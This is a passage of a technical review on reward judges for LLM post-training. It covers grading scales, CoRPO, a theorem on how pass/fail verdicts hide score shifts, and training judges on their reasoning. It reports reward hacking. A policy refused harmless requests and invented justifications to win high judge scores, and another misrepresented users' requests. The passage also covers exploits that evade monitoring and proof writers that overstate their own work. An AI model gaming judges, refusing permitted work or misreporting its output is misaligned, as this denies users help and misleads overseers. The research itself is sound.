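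A later version of the paper compares two scales for these ratings. One has four values (−2, −1, 1 and 2). The other runs from 0 to 10, so it has eleven values, though the paper calls it a 10-point scale.

| | Four values | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Code: average accuracy over 16 attempts | 56% | 37% |
| Code: right in at least one of 16 attempts | 83% | 85% |
| Unfamiliar tasks: average accuracy | 53% | 50% |
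| Unfamiliar tasks: right in at least one attempt | 82% | 82% |

The only large difference is in average accuracy on code. Given sixteen attempts, the policy with eleven values found the right order at least once about as often, but a much smaller share of its attempts were correct. Its average accuracy of 37% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two solutions, which suggests that it often rated both the same.

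Garg and Venkatesh think that the finer scale produced many small differences in reward, and that these led to weak updates. But other things changed along with the number of grades. With four values, the instructions define negative numbers as "incorrect" and positive ones as "correct", and there is no neutral value. On the scale from 0 to 10, the policy has to learn where "probably correct" begins. The reward formula may have changed too. The original version of the paper, which used ratings from 0 to 10, calculated the reward with a smooth function of the difference between the two ratings. The version with four values uses a few fixed rewards, such as 1 for a confident correct ordering and −2 for a confident wrong one.

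Signs make no difference to plain GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. They do matter in the algorithm behind this comparison, Correctness Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), which Garg and Venkatesh designed for graded rewards. It replaces the group's average with the baseline

$$b = \max(R_{\text{min}},\, \bar{R})$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward and $R_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct, here 0. A response that falls short of $R_{\text{min}}$ can never have a positive advantage.

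They introduced this rule because graded rewards can make GRPO reinforce failures. In one of their examples, the policy rated the wrong solution higher and received a reward of −1, but the average of its group was −1.125. Seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would give that average. GRPO would then make the seven mistakes more likely because the eighth was worse, whereas CoRPO would give each of the seven an advantage of −1. A pass-or-fail reward would have given all eight a zero and left the policy unchanged. In a batch from early in training, 18% of all responses were failures with a positive advantage.

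Whether this does harm depends on the task. An agent that can't yet solve a problem may need to move from hopeless attempts to promising ones, and *ARBOR* relies on this. In the code experiment, CoRPO did slightly worse than GRPO on one of the two tests that resembled the training data and better on three of the four unfamiliar ones, so the evidence is mixed even in that experiment.

The values assigned to grades matter under plain GRPO as well, because they affect whether training reinforces or discourages a partial success. Suppose a judge finds that one response fails a criterion, one meets it partly and one meets it fully. With rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the partial success has an advantage of zero, so training does neither. If the same grade earns 0.1 instead of 0.5, the advantage is −0.59 and training discourages the response. If it earns 0.9, the advantage is +0.59 and training reinforces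 it.

The CoRPO result therefore doesn't contradict the small advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for ratings. It comes from comparing two ways for a policy to express confidence, and several features of the scale changed at once. Labelling the four grades 0, 3, 7 and 10, or adding more values to the signed scale, would help show which feature mattered.

### Changes that a pass mark hides

The number of grades also affects what a developer can detect during training. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) models a pass-or-fail verdict as the result of a judge comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. Cole calls a policy change a "stretch" if it moves every score away from the cutoff in proportion to its distance. A stretch changes no verdicts because no score crosses the cutoff.

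For example, suppose a response passes if it scores above 6, and a three-grade judge also calls scores between 4 and 6 "partly met". The table shows a stretch by a factor of 1.5, which moves a score from two points above the cutoff to three points above it.

| Score before | Score after | Pass or fail | Three grades, before | Three grades, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | pass, no change | met | met |
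| 7 | 7.5 | pass, no change | met | met |
| 4.5 | 3.75 | fail, no change | partly met | not met |
| 2 | 0 | fail, no change | not met | not met |

The weaker responses have become worse, but their pass/fail results would be the same as before. A three-grade scale shows the change because one score crosses the second cutoff.

In other cases a stretch might not carry any of the sampled scores across the second cutoff. Cole's theorem removes this element of luck by assuming that the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, before and after the change. If a criterion has a mean score $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a cutoff $\tau$, the pass rate depends only on

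$$\frac{\tau - \mu}{\sigma}$$

When scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a cutoff of 6 is 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, and 31% of scores pass. After the stretch, the mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 3, but the cutoff is still 0.5 standard deviations above the mean and the pass rate is still 31%. The pass rate alone can't determine both the mean and the spread. Adding a second cutoff at 4 makes the change visible, because the share of "partly met" scores falls from 38% to 26%.

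Cole proves that this holds for several correlated criteria together. With pass-or-fail verdicts, two Gaussian sets of scores produce the same pattern of verdicts exactly when one is a stretch of the other, possibly by a different factor for each criterion. With three grades and fixed cutoffs, every factor must be 1, so any stretch changes the pattern. More grades add nothing on this point. But every criterion needs three grades, because scores on a pass-or-fail criterion can still be stretched without changing the pattern.

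Without the Gaussian assumption, three grades don't show any change that stays within a grade, such as a drop from 5.5 to 4.5 in the example. A finer scale would show that drop but not smaller ones.

Even a continuous scale can't distinguish a real improvement from a change in style that raises the judge's scores by the same amounts. For example, a real improvement might raise a policy's score for soundness by 0.8 and its score for clarity by 0.4, and a confident, flattering style might do the same. Telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the judge, such as an answer key or a reference judge. Cole constructed a pair of hypothetical policies like this from real training data. By the model's estimate, their accuracy differed by 18 points, but each of the 2,187 possible combinations of three grades on seven criteria was as common for one policy as for the other.

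To test the theorem, Cole trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on mathematics and science problems while a fixed judge graded seven criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. Cole fitted the Gaussian model to early responses in each subject, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. All 14 stretches could be detected from the three grades but not from pass-or-fail verdicts. With three grades and 1,024 responses, a statistical test would detect each stretch at least 96.5% of the time. The test uses the exact distributions before and after the change, which a developer would have to estimate, so the detection rate would be lower in practice.

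The stretches were artificial, so they confirm the algebra more than they show how policies behave. The theorem also assumes fixed cutoffs, but the estimated cutoffs drifted several times more than sampling noise would explain. Cole's model of ordinary improvement, in which one shared quality moves all the criteria, roughly fitted mathematics and science, but on HealthBench it predicted the verdicts worse than assuming no change. The result also concerns only detection. Cole recommends three grades because they leave fewer ways to escape detection, but did not compare how well policies learn from two grades and from three.

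Ordinary training did not produce an exactly invisible exploit. In ten runs, Cole rewarded good presentation and penalized sound reasoning, and the verdicts in all ten departed from the pattern the model predicts for real improvement. Four searches through the responses for a subset with convincing verdicts and much lower accuracy also failed. The closest subset lost 4.4 points of accuracy, short of the 5 Cole required. Choosing responses for their presentation alone raised accuracy by 5.7 points, because well-presented solutions were more often right. These searches covered only existing responses, and a policy trained longer against the same judge might still find such an exploit.

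## Training the judge on its own reasoning

A judge that reasons before it gives a verdict can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, just as a policy can reach the right answer through bad steps. Developers can train such a judge on its verdicts alone or on its reasoning as well. In ScalePRM, a judge that wrote reasons for its step verdicts trained a better policy than one that did not, as measured against answer keys. For open-ended requests, researchers usually have to measure improvement with a reference judge instead of an answer key.

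### Judges that imitate a stronger judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason with judges that do not. To create training data for smaller judges, they had GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the medical experiments, score about 164,000 responses to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They later used it as the reference judge for the policies trained with those smaller judges.

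The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning along with its score, and then trained with GRPO on the accuracy of their scores. If the reference judge gave a response the score $s$ and the smaller judge gave it $\hat{s}$, the reward was

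$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

so an error of three points still earned 0.89. This second stage mainly corrected badly formatted output, which means that most of what these judges learned about reasoning came from imitation.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their scores from the reference judge collapsed. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and collapsed later. None of the four KL penalty strengths they tried prevented the collapse.

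Wang saw a similar effect of size on arithmetic, with judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. During training, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted rose from its starting rate toward 100%. With a small policy, it covered half that distance in about 19 updates for a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, 26 for a 3-billion one and roughly 190 for a 7-billion one from the same family. Size was not the only factor, because judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families had covered between 37% and 85% of the distance late in training.

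With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, only delayed the decline.

The table compares the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between each judge and the reference judge on a fixed set of 738 responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

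| Judge | Imitated the reference judge's reasoning | Agreement | Policies' final reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | no | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | no | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, reasoning | no | 85.1 | low |
| 8B, reasoning | no | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning | yes | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning (about 980 tokens) | yes | 89.3 | high |
| 8B, reasoning (about 200 tokens) | yes | 86.0 | intermediate |
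| 8B, reasoning (about 43 tokens) | yes | 79.9 | low |

A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics, but the policies trained against it learned to hack it. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than one point, yet only one of them led to high reference scores. As with process reward models, testing a judge on ordinary responses gave little information about how it would score the strange ones that a policy discovers during training.

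Imitating the reference judge's reasoning made a clear difference. Judges that learned to reason only from the accuracy reward led to the same reward hacking as judges that did not reason at all. An untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring gave only a limited improvement. Rubrics that the reference judge wrote for each request improved the judge's agreement but were no substitute for imitation. Longer reasoning helped, and the policies did best when the judge had imitated the reference judge at its highest reasoning effort.

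### High scores for refusing to answer

The responses behind these results cast doubt on the apparent success of reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it consistently used the same strategy. It refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, invented a justification for refusing, and added text to convince the judge that the refusal was correct. The reference judge gave such responses close to full marks.

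The judge's instructions already required very low scores for responses crafted to win high ones. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but the reference judge still did not detect it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the experiment. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. In creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On hard prompts, it scored 39.1% against o3-mini.

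Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. These scores were close to those of o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models of 2025. This policy also won by misleading the judge, partly by misrepresenting what the user had asked for. Policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower.

The exploit changes how to interpret the comparison between judges. By imitating the reference judge's reasoning, a small judge probably learned to make the same mistakes. A policy that learned to exploit those mistakes could then get high scores from both judges. A non-reasoning judge makes more mistakes that the reference judge does not share, so the reference scores revealed when a policy was exploiting them. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why the judges that imitated the reference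 judge most closely produced the policies with the highest reference scores. If so, the ablations identify what raises a policy's score from GPT-OSS-120B, which is not the same as what improves its answers.

A reference judge can therefore reveal only the errors it does not share with the training judge. In the medical experiments, a panel of stronger models caught the weak judge's false credits, and removing the rubric exposed faults that no criterion covered. Neither check would help if every judge accepted the same false justification. OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, so judges from other companies might be harder to fool this way. Liu and colleagues recommend combining several judges and training them on adversarial responses. In their experiment, reading a sample of the responses was enough to find the problem.

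A reference judge can also be too weak for its subject. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 machine-written proofs that experts had marked. GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 95% of the valid proofs but rejected only 32% of the invalid ones for the right reasons. A policy that wrote plausible but invalid proofs would do well with this reference judge without any trick.

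### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Imitation teaches a judge to reason like another model. Developers can instead reward the judge when its reasons match those that people gave. This matters most for judges that choose the better of two responses, because a guess will be right about half the time. Suppose a judge finds a sound reason for its choice on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right on about 80% of pairs, but a quarter of those choices will be lucky guesses. A reward for correct choices reinforces the lucky guesses as strongly as the reasoned choices.

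Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with critiques written by people. When the judges chose correctly, their critiques were still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained only on choices. They then trained a judge with a reward of 1 for the right choice and a bonus if the main points of its critique matched those of the human critique. For data without human critiques, a second model predicted the bonus.

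The bonus raised the judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The judge received the bonus for its critique only if its choice was correct, and accuracy was 62.8% when the researchers dropped this condition. A policy trained with this judge won 52% of comparisons with a policy from a judge trained on choices alone, and lost 39%. These figures average the verdicts of four models from different developers, so they depend less on one model's blind spots than a score from GPT-4.1 does. The winning policy's responses were also shorter.

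Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure the match more strictly. They split each human explanation into separate reasons and ask the judge for its own list. A language model then pairs the two lists, using each reason at most once, so that one vague remark cannot match several specific ones. Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers:

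$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $|H_k|$ the number of human reasons for comparison $k$, and $S_k$ the total score of the best pairing.

One prompt was for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that people preferred. o3's rationale cited the other response's excessive length and failure to name the product, and it matched three of the four human reasons. o3-mini's rationale matched none of them. It cited the winning response's emoji and its label claiming to be under 100 characters, without checking the length. Across the whole test set, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

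Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to hide different goals, and their evidence shows only shortcuts.

To train a judge, they multiply a score for its reasons by 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong, the same multiplicative rule that other developers use for policies. The score for reasons is the average precision,

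$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, I_k$$

where $I_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge lists five, three of which match. If the matches come first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or 0.69. If they come last, it is only 0.36. The judge therefore earns more by putting its most important reasons first.

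| | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general requests | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that only praise one response | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Training on choices alone made the judge's reasons worse. The judge stopped checking details and relied on general praise, yet it earned almost the same reward for correct choices as the judge that also trained on reasons. A developer who tracked only the accuracy of its choices would have missed the change. In creative writing, where the data came from different annotators, the judge that also trained on reasons did slightly better than the judge before training, while the one trained on choices alone did clearly worse.

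Judges that gave better reasons also made better choices on new material. On two benchmarks for judges, average accuracy rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter judge. But the reward still has to depend on the choice as well, because when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge's choices stopped following from its reasoning.

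They then used both kinds of judge to train policies. In creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2, the policy trained with the judge that learned from reasons scored 69.1%, and the other policy scored 62.0%. On hard prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error. The misleading refusals also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, so a higher score is only weak evidence of better writing.

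Matching human reasons is also an imperfect target, since a judge gets no credit for a real fault that the annotators overlooked. Human critiques are expensive too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, therefore used 12,000 comparisons with critiques and 48,000 without. A helper model learned from the critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. If the judge's critique gets $m$ points right, omits $u$ and misstates $e$, its score is

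$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that gets three of five points right and omits the other two scores 0.75. If it misstates one of those two instead of omitting it, the score drops to 0.67, so a false criticism lowers the score more than an omission does. The score again counts only when the judge's choice is right.

If every sampled choice for a pair is wrong, GRPO provides no training signal. The judge then revises one critique using the list of missed points, without being told which response is better. If the revision leads to the right choice, training includes it. Li and colleagues report higher accuracy on seven benchmarks than with either of two earlier methods that reward critiques.

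### Checking the faults that a proof judge reports

In mathematics, a judge's criticism can be true or false regardless of what any annotator wrote. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a judge that lists the faults in a proof and then scores it 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. DeepSeek first rewarded the judge with $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is an expert's. Under this reward, a judge could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the faults it listed did not exist.

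To close the loophole, DeepSeek had experts rate the judge's analyses and trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to predict their ratings. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0.5. A judge that gives it 0.5 because of an imaginary error used to earn a reward of 1, but now earns 0 if the meta-verifier rejects its analysis. A judge that points to a real error but gives the proof a score of 0 earns a reward of 0.5.

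With this reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured the quality, so some of the increase could come from analyses that exploit its errors. New quality ratings from a reference judge or from experts would be better evidence. This is the paper's only comparison with and without the check, and DeepSeek did not report how well a proof writer does when its judge was trained on scores alone.

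Kong and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison. They trained two versions of the same 35-billion-parameter model to judge proofs. One version's reward depended only on its verdict, while the other's also depended on how well its analysis matched an expert's. They tested only the verdicts, on 94 new proofs.

| Proof judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
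|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained on verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and analysis | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more training data | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight checks per proof | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. Rewarding the analysis improved the verdicts, but the 4.8-point gain in rejected proofs amounts to fewer than five proofs. More training data, including repaired proofs as examples of valid ones, made a much larger difference.

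In the last row, the judge accepts a proof only if it passes all eight checks. The judge misses 23% of invalid proofs in a single check, so if the checks were independent, fewer than one in 100,000 invalid proofs would pass all eight. In fact 15% did, so the judge tends to overlook the same faults each time.

A criticism is easier to verify when it points to something specific. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) trains a judge of images and rewards it for identifying real faults as well as for its verdict. Having the judge draw boxes around the faulty regions, with separate rewards for the boxes and the verdict, worked better than having it write explanations.

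DeepSeek also uses the meta-verifier to label new proofs. The judge analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If it confirms enough of the harshest analyses, the proof gets their score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek reasons that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely.

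The proof writer has to judge its own work as well. Before DeepSeek trained it to do so, it often declared a proof correct even when the judge easily found errors. It now writes a proof followed by an evaluation, and its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{evaluation}})$$

where the reward for the evaluation depends on both its score and the meta-verifier's opinion of it. A worthless proof with an honest and accurate evaluation earns 0.24, but the same proof earns nothing if the writer claims it is perfect. A correct proof that the writer recognises as correct earns 1.

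Mathematical experts graded this policy's best proofs, a human check that Liu and colleagues' policies did not have. They found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave the policy 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The system had started with 64 attempts at each problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The grades are strong evidence that the system as a whole writes valid proofs, but they do not separate the effect of checking the judge's criticisms from that of the extra computation.
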